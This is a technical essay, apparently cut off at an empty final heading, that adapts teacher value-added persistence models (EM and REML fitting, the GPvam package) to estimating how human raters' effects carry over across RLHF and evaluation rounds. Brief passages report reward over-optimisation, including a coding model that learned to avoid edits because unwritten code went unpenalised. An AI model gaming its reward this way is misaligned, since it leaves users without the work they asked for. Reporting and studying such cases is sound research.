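*Models for Value-Added Modeling of Teacher Effects* (McCaffrey, Lockwood and colleagues, 2004) gives a general equation that includes several earlier methods as special cases. Let u₁ be the effect of the first-year teacher and u₂ that of the second-year teacher. The first-year score is μ₁ + u₁ + e₁. The second-year score depends on how much of the first-year teacher's effect we assume persists. The last column of the table gives an example with μ₂ = 4, u₁ = 0.5, u₂ = −0.2, α = 0.18 and no error.

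| Persistence | Second-year score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ₂ + u₂ + e₂ | 3.80 |
| Complete | μ₂ + u₁ + u₂ + e₂ | 4.30 |
| Variable | μ₂ + αu₁ + u₂ + e₂ | 3.89 |
| Generalized | μ₂ + u₁₂ + u₂ + e₂ | 3.85, if u₁₂ is 0.05 |

Under zero persistence, only the current teacher affects a student's score. Under complete persistence, an earlier teacher's effect stays at full strength in all later scores. Tennessee's teacher evaluation system used this assumption, and its designers called their method the layered model because each year adds another teacher's effect on top of the earlier ones. Under variable persistence, α, the fraction of an earlier effect that remains, is estimated from the data. If an earlier teacher's effect was 0.5 points and α is 0.18, then 0.09 points remain. Zero and complete persistence correspond to α = 0 and α = 1.

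All four versions allow a pupil's errors e₁ and e₂ to be correlated. A bright pupil tends to score above expectation every year, whoever the teacher is, and allowing for this correlation avoids attributing all of those higher scores to the teachers.

With more years, each pair of years has its own α. A third-year score under variable persistence is:

score₃ = μ₃ + α₃₁u₁ + α₃₂u₂ + u₃ + e₃

Five years require ten such parameters. The effect could fade by the same proportion every year, making α₃₁ the product of two equal yearly fractions, but it doesn't have to. Nor does α have to lie between 0 and 1. It would be negative if Ben knew that Ana was generous and marked her outputs down too far to compensate.

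A common shortcut is to analyse the gain from one year to the next. Under variable persistence, the gain is:

score₂ − score₁ = (μ₂ − μ₁) + (α − 1)u₁ + u₂ + (e₂ − e₁)

The first teacher's effect cancels out of the gain only if α is 1. If α is 0.18 and u₁ is 0.5, it lowers the gain by 0.41 points, so Mr Reed looks worse because his pupils previously had an excellent teacher. A developer would make the same error by judging second-round raters on how far they changed the first scores. If Ben scores from scratch, α is 0 and all of Ana's leniency is subtracted from his result.

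### Why one teacher can need several effects

Variable persistence still assumes that every teacher's later effect is the same fraction of their current one. If Ms Shaw's effect on this year's scores is twice Mr Hill's, her effect on next year's scores must also be twice his. Mariano, McCaffrey and Lockwood (2010), in *A Model for Teacher Effects From Longitudinal Data Without Assuming Vertical Scaling*, point out that this assumption may not fit the data when tests use different scales or their mix of topics changes from grade to grade. A teacher who is excellent at arithmetic may raise this year's scores a lot but do little for scores on a later test that is mostly geometry.

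Their generalized persistence model therefore gives each teacher a separate effect for the current year and for every later year. In the table, u₁₂ is the first-year teacher's effect on the second-year score. The analyst estimates the correlations among a teacher's effects along with the variances. If every correlation is 1, the model reduces to variable persistence.

In the school data that Karl and colleagues analysed, first-grade teachers' effects on first-grade scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with their effects on scores in each of the next three grades, so the current effect accounts for only about 36% of the variance in each later one. The later effects were much more strongly correlated with one another, at 0.92 to 0.995. Karl and colleagues therefore also fitted a reduced version of the model that gives each teacher one current effect and one later effect shared by all future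 years. Fitting it took 7% of the time needed for the full version, and the two versions' estimates of the current effects had a correlation of at least 0.998.

Something similar could happen with ratings if the instructions change. If round 1 asks about accuracy and round 2 about overall quality, Ana's leniency about accuracy may poorly predict how much her round 1 score influences Ben's round 2 score.

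A wrong assumption about persistence may distort the estimated variances more than the ranking of teachers. McCaffrey and colleagues simulated scores with α between 0.11 and 0.30, then fitted a model that assumed complete persistence. The estimated teacher effects still correlated with the true ones at least 95% as strongly as when the assumption was right. But in real scores from 678 pupils in five suburban schools, the estimated variance between third-grade teachers was 83% larger when α was estimated than when it was fixed at 1. A developer who wants to know how much raters differ, and not only who is the most lenient, has more reason to estimate α.

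### Predict, update, repeat

These statistical models have many unknowns, some of which are multiplied together, such as α and u₁. Lockwood, McCaffrey and colleagues (2007) used Bayesian methods in *Bayesian Methods for Scalable Multivariate Value-Added Assessment*, and the results of such methods can depend on the chosen priors. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed scores most probable, doesn't require priors, but at the time it was practical only for small data sets.

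Karl and colleagues made it practical with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm relies on the fact that either half of the problem is fairly easy once the other half is solved. If we knew the variances, we could predict the teachers' effects with the standard formula for mixed-effects models. If we knew the effects, we could calculate their variance. The algorithm alternates between the two:

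1. Start with a guess for the means, the variances and α.
2. Predict every teacher's effect from these values, and calculate how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Set the variance of the teacher effects to the average of each squared prediction plus the variance of its error. Update the means, the error variances and α in light of the same predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood changes by less than one part in ten million.

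An example with raters shows why step 3 adds the uncertainty. Suppose four raters each score four outputs whose quality we know, and the error variance is 1. Their scores differ from the outputs' true quality by an average of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 points. We start by guessing that the rater variance is 1. With four scores per rater, shrinkage keeps 80% of each average deviation, so the predicted rater effects are 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. The average of their squares is 0.4, and each prediction has an error variance of 0.2. Adding the two gives a new rater variance estimate of 0.6.

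The next two rounds give 0.49 and 0.44, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.375. This is correct because the raters' averages have a mean square of 0.625, and 0.25 of that is the error left after averaging four scores. Without the added uncertainty, the estimate would keep falling to zero, because shrunken predictions vary less than the true effects. A variance calculated from the predictions alone is therefore too small, which makes the next predictions shrink even more.

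To update α, the algorithm holds the predicted effects and their uncertainty fixed and finds the fractions of the earlier effects that best account for the later scores. This takes a single step because the equations for α are linear once everything else is fixed.

Plain maximum likelihood treats the estimated means as exact, which makes the variances slightly too small. *Motivating REML via Prediction-Error Covariances in EM Updates for Linear Mixed Models* (Karl, 2026) explains how restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this. REML uses the same equations for the predictions in step 2, but includes the uncertainty of the means in step 3. With no random effects, REML divides the sum of the squared residuals by the number of scores minus the number of estimated means. If ten scores have two estimated means and the squared residuals sum to 8, the error variance is 1.0 by REML and 0.8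 by maximum likelihood.

EM is slow, and took 431 rounds to fit the full generalized persistence model to the school data. Newton-Raphson methods, which use the curvature of the likelihood to take larger steps, usually need far fewer. But they often fail when effects are almost perfectly correlated, because a step can land on a covariance matrix that implies a negative variance. The later effects of first-grade teachers, for example, have correlations of up to 0.995. Karl and colleagues show that EM updates keep the covariance matrix of the teacher effects valid as long as the covariance matrix of the errors is valid.

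Like similar methods, EM can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Karl and colleagues advise trying several starting values, although they found that the choice did not affect the results of their own analyses.

### Why sparse matrices matter

The matrix S, which links scores to effects, would have 26,019 rows and 4,781 columns for the school data, or about 124 million entries. But a pupil has had at most five teachers by the end of fifth grade, so each row has at most five nonzero entries, and at least 99.9% of the matrix is zeros. A sparse matrix stores only the nonzero entries and their positions, which saves memory and avoids the time needed to multiply by zero.

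There are 4,781 columns because most teachers have more than one effect. The data include 338 first-grade teachers with five effects each, 318 second-grade teachers with four, 306 third-grade teachers with three, 321 fourth-grade teachers with two and 259 fifth-grade teachers with one. Variable persistence would need only 1,542 effects, one for each teacher.

Sparsity depends on each score having few earlier contributors. Ratings would usually meet this condition too, because even heavily reviewed outputs are rarely reviewed by more than a few people.

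### Preparing data for GPvam

The R package GPvam runs this algorithm. Its manual, by Karl, Yang and Lohr (2026), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Multiple Membership Mixed Models Used in Value-Added Modeling*, lists four required columns, which would translate to ratings as follows:

| Column | In schools | In ratings |
|---|---|---|
| y | Test score | Score |
| student | Pupil | Output |
| teacher | Teacher | Rater |
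| year | School year | Round |

The AI model that produced each output would go in a fifth column, as a fixed effect. The user then chooses one of five options for persistence: generalized, reduced generalized, variable, complete or zero. Generalized persistence and REML are the defaults. To get α, the user has to select variable persistence, and has to request the standard error of α separately because it can take a long time to calculate.

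GPvam accepts only one row for each pupil and year, so if two raters score the same output in the same round, the analyst would need to adapt the code or use other software.

If a score is missing but the teacher is known, the row should stay in the data, because that teacher may still affect the pupil's later scores. If the teacher is unknown, GPvam attaches no teacher effect to that year, which is the same as assuming an average teacher. Likewise for ratings, if the first rater is unknown, the model would carry no rater effect into the second score, even if that rater was very lenient.

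The package also includes simulated scores for 1,250 pupils over three years, with a true α of 0.4. A new user can check that the program recovers this value before trusting it with real data.

### Estimates from a large school district

Karl and colleagues applied the algorithm to mathematics scores from a large urban school district in the United States. The data contain 26,019 scores from 9,295 pupils, who were in first grade in 1997–1998 and whom the district tested over five years. Under variable persistence, these fractions of a teacher's effect remained in later scores:

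| Teacher's grade | One year later | Two years later | Three years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.16 | |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.09 | | |
| Fourth | 0.29 | | | |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so every estimate is far enough below 1 to reject complete persistence. Every estimate is also at least four standard errors above zero, so some of the effect remains. McCaffrey and Lockwood used the same data but gave each pupil a random effect, and they found similar values, from 0.09 to 0.34. The earlier study of 678 pupils also rejected complete persistence, with estimates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, but its standard errors of 0.2 were too large to rule out zero.

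Most of the first-grade teachers' effects disappeared within a year, and the rest lasted. If the effects had fallen to 18% of the previous year's size every year, only about 3% would have remained after two years and 0.1% after four. An analyst who estimated α from two rounds and assumed a constant rate of fading would badly underestimate how much of the effect remained in later rounds.

A low α may mean that later tests cover other topics, rather than that pupils forget what they learn. We can't use these numbers for raters, because teachers affect later scores through what pupils know, whereas a rater would affect them in some other way, for example if a second rater sees the first score. A developer would have to estimate α from ratings.

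Karl and colleagues suggest the method could suit any setting where a unit passes through a sequence of higher-level units and someone records a result after each one. Their examples include patients who see several doctors and workers who change employers. An output that different raters score in successive rounds also fits this description.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

Estimating α requires pupils to mix between classes. Suppose two first-grade teachers have effects of +0.5 and −0.5, and some pupils of each go on to Mr Reed's class. Mr Reed affects both groups equally, so if the groups are otherwise alike and their second-grade scores differ by 0.18 points, α is 0.18. This comparison is impossible if whole classes always move up together.

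Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Persistence of School-Level Value-Added*, had this difficulty when they estimated the effects of schools instead of teachers. Most pupils changed schools only once, between fifth and sixth grade, so Briggs and Weeks judged that five years of data could support one persistence parameter instead of ten. In reading, their estimate was 0.64 when they applied the same α to every earlier grade, but 0.10 when they assumed that differences between schools in the first year of data never faded. In mathematics, the estimates were 0.51 and 0.48. When pupils are poorly mixed across schools, the estimate can depend on an assumption that the data can hardly test.

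Teachers' effects must be unrelated to which pupils they teach, just as raters' effects must be unrelated to which AI models they rate. McCaffrey and colleagues simulated classes with different shares of fast-learning pupils. The correlation between a teacher's estimated effect and the share of fast learners in the class was 0.79 when they ignored the link between a pupil's scores in different years, and 0.47 when they included it. When the fast learners were concentrated in one of two schools that never exchanged pupils, the correlation was 0.79 even when they included the link.

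First-year estimates need particular caution because the data contain no earlier scores to show how pupils were already performing. Estimates from the first round of ratings need the same caution, especially if the first raters did not receive their outputs at random.

Scores must be missing at random, meaning that whether a score is missing may depend on the observed data but not on anything else related to the missing score. This looks doubtful in the school district, where only about 21% of pupils had all five scores, and those pupils often scored more than half a standard deviation higher than pupils with one or two. McCaffrey and Lockwood therefore tried models in which a pupil's unobserved ability affected how many scores were available, or in which average scores differed with the pattern of missing years. The estimated teacher effects barely changed, with correlations of 0.98 or higher.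 One reason is that scores from pupils with few scores already count for less. On average, each score from a pupil with five had about three times the weight of a score from a pupil with one.

A developer who rescores only the outputs with low first scores still meets this assumption if the analysis includes those first scores, but a developer who chooses outputs because of unrecorded user complaints probably doesn't.

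The standard version also assumes that each grade has its own teachers. GPvam adds the year to every teacher's name, so it treats a person who teaches in two years as two unrelated people. This loses little information when teachers stay in one grade and the data follow a single cohort. But raters often work in several rounds, and the model would treat the same rater as a different person in each round.

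Suppose Ana scores an output in round 1 and Ben scores it in round 2. With the AI model's quality included, the second score is:

score₂ = μ₂ + q + α × (Ana's leniency in round 1) + (Ben's leniency in round 2) + e₂

The equation includes α, which measures carry-over, but not Ana's leniency in round 2, which affects only the outputs she scores in that round. GPvam assumes that her leniencies in the two rounds are uncorrelated, so it cannot estimate how stable her leniency is. If Ana is consistent, her 500 scores from round 1 are strong evidence of her leniency in round 2, but GPvam does not use them to estimate it. Karl and colleagues say that the algorithm could be extended to units that appear more than once, which would take careful record-keeping but leave the basic steps of predicting and updating unchanged.

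## Where would carried-over effects arise in AI training and evaluation?

A rater's effect can carry over only if something lasts from one rating to the next, as a pupil does from one school year to the next. In human feedback, that could be an output, a conversation or a line of AI models. Nobody appears to have published a persistence model fitted to human feedback, so all three applications are proposals.

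| What lasts | Example of a later score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| An output | Ben rescores an answer after seeing Ana's score | Ana α, Ben 1 |
| A conversation | Ben rates the second reply after Ana chose the first | Ana α, Ben 1 |
| A line of AI models | Chloe rates version 2, for which Ana supplied 60% of the training labels and Ben 40% | Ana 0.6α, Ben 0.4α, Chloe 1 |

The persistence parameter, α, would have a different value in each case.

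### An output that people score in turn

The comparison between two teachers whose pupils move on to the same class also works for raters. Say Ana is 1 point more lenient than Chloe, and each scores a random half of a batch. If Ben later scores the whole batch and his scores average 0.3 points higher on Ana's half, α is 0.3.

Giving Ben a weight of 1 can make him look closer to average than he is when he scores alone. If his score is 30% the earlier score and 70% his own opinion, it includes only 70% of his leniency, and the persistence model would report this smaller amount as his effect. If he also scores some outputs without seeing earlier scores, the analyst can use weights of 0.3 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben on the others. If Ana's leniency seems to affect the scores he gave blind too, the cause must be something else, such as how the developer assigned the outputs.

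*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a similar procedure for labelling phrases of pushback or affirmation in language models' answers. Annotators in other languages first saw a lead annotator's labels on an English translation, then highlighted phrases in the original. They could override the lead annotator and sometimes did. When the Hindi and Yoruba annotators both disagreed with the English labels, the English annotator had made a mistake. The procedure made it easier to train ten annotators, but they all saw the same person's labels first, so there is no contrast between lead annotators from which to estimate α. Using two or more lead annotators, assigned at random, would provide that contrast.

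### A conversation that annotators steer

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons through chat. At each turn, a crowdworker saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it. Conversations tended to improve when workers wanted help and chose the more helpful reply, and to get worse when they were testing for harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. A choice at one turn therefore affected what the worker judged at the next.

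However, the same person judged every turn. If Ana chooses the first reply and then rates the second, her weight in the second score is 1 + α. The analyst can separate her direct effect from the carried-over one only by assuming that she is equally lenient at both turns. Having a different annotator rate the second reply would be better.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one of the paper's two annotation procedures, annotators read a conversation that they had no part in and judge only the last reply. If Ana chose the first reply, Ben chose the second and Chloe rates the third, the weights are α₃₁ for Ana, α₃₂ for Ben and 1 for Chloe. But ordinary users produced many of these conversations, and the analyst would need a record of who chose each reply.

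Ana's leniency cancels out when she chooses between two replies, but her taste carries over. If she likes jokes, Chloe takes over a jokey conversation and may rate the next reply higher or lower because of it. The generalized persistence model suits this case best because it gives Ana a separate effect on later scores, instead of a fixed fraction of her effect on current scores.

If Chloe compares two replies instead of rating one, both continue the same conversation, so any general effect on her standards cancels out. The conversation can still favor one AI model, for example because Ana kept choosing that model's replies. When Nie and colleagues compared a new version of a model with its predecessor, they prevented this by continuing each conversation with a randomly selected reply, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. A developer could measure the carry-over by selecting replies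 randomly in half of the conversations, letting annotators' choices decide in the other half, and comparing the later ratings.

### An AI model trained on earlier labels

Developers usually collect feedback, train an AI model and then collect feedback on the new version. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF in production is rarely a single pass. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly once a week, and Meta describes longer series of training rounds in *Llama 2* (2023), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *CharacterFlywheel*.

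| Project | Rounds | What happened to earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About five weeks of roughly weekly updates | They mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained new AI models each time |
| Llama 2 | Weekly batches of comparisons and five RLHF versions | Version 3 learned only from version 2's outputs; later versions also used the best outputs from earlier rounds |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds | The reward model used all comparisons so far, but direct preference optimisation, which trains the AI model on comparisons directly, used only the latest |
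| CharacterFlywheel | Fifteen versions | Reward models used all batches so far |

The cycle can be much faster when users supply the feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor can release a retrained coding model as often as every five hours.

The developer's choices partly determine how much of an early annotator's effect remains. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) identifies three choices that determine what passes between rounds: which comparisons to keep, which reward models to use and which version of the AI model to start from. Suppose Ana supplied 60% of the first batch of labels and none afterwards. If the developer keeps every equal-sized batch, her share of the data falls to 30% after the second batch and 20% after the third. Even if the developer discards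 all her labels and restarts from the original AI model, she may still have some influence, because the version she helped to train wrote the answers that the next annotators compare.

Here too, a rater's taste carries over, perhaps for long or flattering answers, but leniency does not, because a reward model that adds 1 point to every answer doesn't change which answers the AI model is trained to favor. There is some evidence that the source of labels matters. The Llama 2 developers observed that different annotation vendors could produce "markedly different downstream model performance", although this observation was about example answers written for fine-tuning, not comparisons.

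### Why one line of AI models is not enough

This third case is the hardest to analyse because every output of version 2 has the same past annotators. With the weights from the earlier table, Chloe's score is:

score₂ = μ₂ + α × (0.6 × Ana's effect + 0.4 × Ben's effect) + Chloe's effect + e₂

The middle part is the same for all of version 2's outputs, so we can't use the data to separate it from μ₂, the average for the round. If scores rise by 0.4 points between versions, Ana and Ben's tastes may account for 0.1 of that or for none of it. Rating more outputs wouldn't help, and neither would adding more rounds, since each new round brings its own general change.

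Bai and colleagues describe a version of this problem. They warn that changes in their pool of crowdworkers during the project make it harder to judge how well repeated training worked. At one stage, about 20 people supplied 80% of the data, so a few arrivals or departures could have affected it.

A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch of existing conversations, but only 57.2% in the October batch. A model that also used the October data predicted 72.1% of the October choices. The annotators' tastes may have changed between batches, but so may the replies and the topics. The developers kept the guidelines largely consistent, so changes to them are unlikely to explain the drop.

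Briggs and Weeks had the same difficulty with schools, because a school's pupils usually move on together, so they relied on the change from elementary to middle school. They considered using pupils who transferred at other times, but those pupils are unlikely to be typical. Comparing the main line of AI models with abandoned training runs would raise a similar problem, because developers often abandon runs that are going badly.

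Even the mixing between elementary and middle school gave unstable answers. Briggs and Weeks estimated persistence in reading for two groups of pupils, each time under two assumptions about differences between schools in the first year of data:

| Pupils' middle schools | First-year differences fade like later ones | First-year differences never fade |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of sixth-graders came from one elementary school | 0.53 | 0.41 |
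| No elementary school supplied more than a quarter of sixth-graders | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The reading data covered 29,126 pupils from hundreds of schools, but a single line of AI models is like one pupil, however many outputs it produces.

### An experiment with parallel training runs

A developer could create the missing contrast by training several AI models on labels from different people:

1. Assign annotators at random to group P or group Q, and have both groups judge the same pairs of answers.
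2. Train a copy of the same AI model on each group's labels, with identical settings.
3. Make two copies of each result. For one copy, P labels the second round, and for the other, Q does.
4. Train all four copies again. A common panel that took no part in the labelling then rates their outputs without knowing which copy produced them.

Suppose P's taste for a warm tone is 0.5 points above average and Q's is 0.5 below. The panel rates warmth. If 10% of the first-round group's effect and 30% of the second-round group's effect remain at the end, and the average score is 5, the results are:

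| First-round labels | Second-round labels | Panel's score for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | 5.2 |
| P | Q | 4.9 |
| Q | P | 5.1 |
| Q | Q | 4.8 |

The copies that started with P average 5.05 and those that started with Q average 4.95. Dividing this difference of 0.1 by the 1-point difference in taste gives α = 0.1 for the first round. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the second round. General improvement between rounds and the panel's leniency affect all four copies equally, so they cancel.

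A real experiment would need more than two groups of annotators, because any two groups differ by chance in many ways besides their taste for warmth. It would also need several training runs per group, because random choices during training make runs differ even with identical labels. If annotators and training randomness each produce differences with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, one run per group can't distinguish them. Four runs per group would let researchers estimate the effect of training randomness and would reduce its standard deviation in each group's average to 0.15 points. Wolf and colleagues used eight runs for most of their results.

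Smaller groups make the effect easier to detect, as long as each group still supplies enough labels. If individual tastes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the averages for groups of five have a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.22 for groups of 20.

In a partial precedent, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained AI models to earn high scores from one of the two. Both reward models gave these AI models similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Because they split the comparisons rather than the annotators, the same people could have contributed to both halves. An experiment on annotators should therefore include a similar random split as a control, to measure how much disagreement arises without any difference in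 who did the labelling.

Cost is the main obstacle, since eight groups with four runs each would require 32 training runs per round. Using small models would make this affordable. Wolf and colleagues used one with 410 million parameters, though a larger reward model simulated their annotators. But results from small models may not apply to large ones. In Bai and colleagues' study, RLHF worsened small models' performance on many standard tests but improved large models' performance.

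Influence functions offer a partial check that takes less computation. They estimate how a reward model would change if one label counted for slightly more or less. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to detect biased labels in simulated experiments. Adding up the influence of all of Ana's labels would estimate her effect on the reward model, but not on the AI model that learns from it.

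### Why the effects may not add up

The persistence equations multiply each past rater's effect by a fixed fraction and add the results. Training can break this rule at several points.

Majority votes are one place where carried-over effects would arise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If a developer trains on majority verdicts, removing these annotators reverses the labels for those prompts and leaves the other labels unchanged. The study does not establish whether such filtering improves reward models.

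Fitting a reward model to pooled votes is also nonlinear in the raters' preferences. Suppose Ana's log-odds of choosing the longer of two answers are 4 and Ben's are −1, so they choose it 98% and 27% of the time. With equal numbers of votes, the longer answer wins 63% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 0.51 higher. Doubling Ana's log-odds to 8 would raise that lead only to 0.55, because she already chooses the longer answer nearly every time.

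A related difficulty is that the benefit people get from an AI model is not a linear function of its parameters. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) therefore summarise the AI model's choices in a measure called impact. If everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features, each person's benefit is a weighted sum of the components of impact, so benefits can be averaged across people. This could help combine the panel's verdicts, but the path from annotators' labels to the AI model's behaviour remains nonlinear.

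Training can also enlarge a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, and that training could then amplify the shift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, without new data. If the hypothesis is right, α could exceed 1, whereas the estimates for teachers were all far below 1.

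Version 12 of Meta's characters was over-optimised. The reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and version 12 did not improve user engagement. Nie and colleagues then changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell. Effects like this, which grow until developers notice and intervene, don't persist at a fixed rate.

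The same can happen without an unusual rater. Cursor's coding model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until the developers changed the reward function.

Earlier training can also limit what later annotators can change. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, AI models that had exploited flaws in the first reward model often failed to recover with further training, even on new labels. Restarting from the original AI model each time avoided this. In the four-copy experiment's table, the first-round group makes a difference of 0.1 points whichever group labels the second round. An interaction between rounds would make these differences unequal. If the difference were 0.1 with P's second-round labels and 0.4 with Q's, no single α could describe both.

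The developer could also train some copies on an equal mixture of P's and Q's labels. If the effects are additive, these copies should score midway between those trained only on P's labels and those trained only on Q's. If they score much closer to one group, α applies only to the mixture of annotators used to estimate it.

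## Do raters stay equally lenient from one evaluation round to the next?

A developer who wants to use Ana's round 1 scores to correct her round 2 scores needs to know whether she stayed equally lenient, and the persistence parameter, α, doesn't show this. In the few studies available, most people kept much the same standard for a few days, but an individual exam marker's standard was hard to predict from one year to the next. When a new version of an LLM judge replaced an old one, its essay marking changed sharply.

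### Correlating leniency between rounds

The simplest test is to estimate each rater's leniency separately in each round and correlate the two sets of estimates. The result will usually be too low, because both sets contain random error. The remedy uses the reliability of the estimates, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between raters:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability in round 1 × reliability in round 2)

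If the observed correlation is 0.40 and the reliability is 0.60 in each round, the true correlation is about 0.40/0.60 = 0.67.

To find the reliability, the analyst subtracts the error variance from the variance of the estimates, then divides the result by the variance of the estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 0.50 and their squared standard errors average 0.20, the reliability is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50 = 0.60. Goldhaber, Cowan and Walch (2012) make the same kind of correction to estimates of teachers' effects in *Is a Good Elementary Teacher Always Good?*

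The formula assumes the errors in the two rounds are independent. If Ana scores the same outputs twice, her liking for particular outputs affects both estimates and makes her general leniency look more stable than it is. If the second round covers different AI models, her taste for some of them can make her look less stable. New outputs from the same AI models work best.

A precise estimate also requires many raters. With 20 raters, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.05 to 0.72. Correcting it by dividing both ends by 0.60 gives −0.09 to 1.19, which includes both 0 and 1. With 200 raters, the corrected interval is 0.46 to 0.85.

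### Estimates that are already shrunk

Software for random effects usually shrinks its estimates of rater leniency towards zero before reporting them. If every rater gave the same number of scores, shrinkage multiplies all the estimates by the same factor and leaves the correlation between rounds unchanged. In most projects, though, some raters give far more scores than others, so the factor differs between raters and the correlation can change.

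Suppose leniency has a variance of 1 in each round and a true correlation of 0.67 between rounds. Half the raters give many scores, so estimates of their leniency have a reliability of 0.9. The other half give few, so the reliability of their estimates is 0.3.

| Estimates | Covariance between rounds | Variance in each round | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshrunk | 0.67 | 2.22 | 0.30 |
| Unshrunk, after subtracting the error variance | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
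| Shrunk | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The shrunk estimates give 0.50, which is too low, but dividing that by the average reliability of 0.60 gives 0.83, which is too high. Shrinkage has already reduced the influence of the raters with the noisiest estimates, so this division partly corrects for the same noise twice.

A worse problem occurs when the statistical model shares information between rounds. If it gives each rater one constant leniency, the estimates for the two rounds are identical and their correlation is 1 whatever the raters did. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) has a milder version of this problem. Ten raters marked essays over four days, and the statistical model pulled each rater's estimated severity for a day towards the previous day's estimate. The published severities for the first and fourth days correlate at 0.91,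 but some of that agreement comes from the model.

The two safe options are to correlate unshrunk leniency estimates from different rounds and correct for noise, and to fit one statistical model that gives each rater a separate leniency in each round and directly estimates the correlation between rounds.

### Predicting a held-out round

A correlation doesn't show how leniency changes. For that, an analyst can fit several statistical models to the earlier rounds and see which best predicts the next one:

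| Leniency | Equation for rater r in round t | Forecast for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | uᵣₜ = uᵣ | The rater's average leniency so far |
| Drifting | uᵣₜ = φuᵣ,ₜ₋₁ + dᵣₜ | φ times the rater's latest leniency |
| Round-specific | uᵣₜ is a fresh draw each round | Zero, as for an average rater |

The drifting version is called autoregressive because each round's leniency depends on the previous round's. A rater keeps a share φ of last round's leniency, and a new random change d is added. If Ana's leniency was +1.0, +0.6 and +0.2 in three rounds and φ is 0.8, the forecast for the fourth round is +0.6 (her average) if leniency is constant, +0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) if it drifts, and 0 if it is independent from round to round.

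The analyst can check these forecasts against the difference between Ana's and Ben's scores for the same fourth-round output, which depends on her leniency minus his. Ana's raw scores can't be used because they also depend on the unknown quality of the new outputs. Taking the difference cancels out that quality, along with any change that affected both raters equally. The analyst must exclude the fourth round's scores from the leniency estimates. Otherwise the round-specific version has an unfair advantage, because it can adapt to the scores it is supposed to predict.

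Even a fairly high correlation between rounds improves forecasts of a rater's leniency only modestly. Suppose again that the true correlation is 0.67, leniency has a variance of 1, and one earlier round provides estimates with a reliability of 0.60. If the analyst knows these values, the average squared error in forecasting a rater's next leniency is 1.00 with round-specific leniency, 0.80 with constant leniency and 0.73 with drifting leniency. The constant version does worse than the drifting one because it doesn't discount the earlier estimate for changes in leniency between rounds.

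Two rounds are too few to tell whether leniency drifts or whether each rater has a lasting leniency plus a temporary deviation in every round, since either could produce a correlation of 0.67. If leniency drifts, the correlation should fall to about 0.44 between rounds two apart and 0.30 between rounds three apart. If raters have a lasting leniency with temporary deviations, it should stay at 0.67. This second pattern is common enough in other measurements that an analyst with four or more rounds should include it as a fourth candidate.

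Uto's study is a partial example. The ten raters marked essays by 134 Japanese university students on a five-point scale, covering a quarter of the essays each day in random order. Uto compared a statistical model in which rater severity drifts from day to day with one that estimates severity independently each day. The two were compared on WAIC, which measures how well a fitted model should predict new data of the same kind. Lower is better, and the model with drifting severity scored 3,134, compared with 3,152 for the other.

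That comparison used WAIC, which doesn't test forecasts for a whole new day. It also didn't include a model with constant severity, which might have done nearly as well. Six of the ten raters changed little or not at all over the four days. On a scale where students' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the least stable rater's severity moved between −0.94 and −0.36, and another's fell from 0.44 to 0.05. By comparison, the raters' severities on the first day covered a range of 1.38.

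In Uto's simulations with two raters per essay, allowing for drift reduced the typical error in the estimated severities from 0.40 to 0.28. When every rater marked every essay, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.17, so allowing for drift helped more when data were scarce. These simulations favour the model that allows for drift because the same model generated the data. The result also depends on the prior. Assuming that raters hardly ever drift made the estimated changes too small, while treating every day as independent made raters with a stable severity appear to fluctuate.

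A rater can also change within a round. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a rater's score depend on the quality of the previous item, since an ordinary answer may get a lower score after a brilliant one. It also lets discrimination change gradually through learning or fatigue. If a developer always shows AI model A's answers straight after those of a much better model B, the effect of the previous answer will look like severity towards A. Giving each rater a different random order, as Uto did, prevents this.

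### When every rater drifts together

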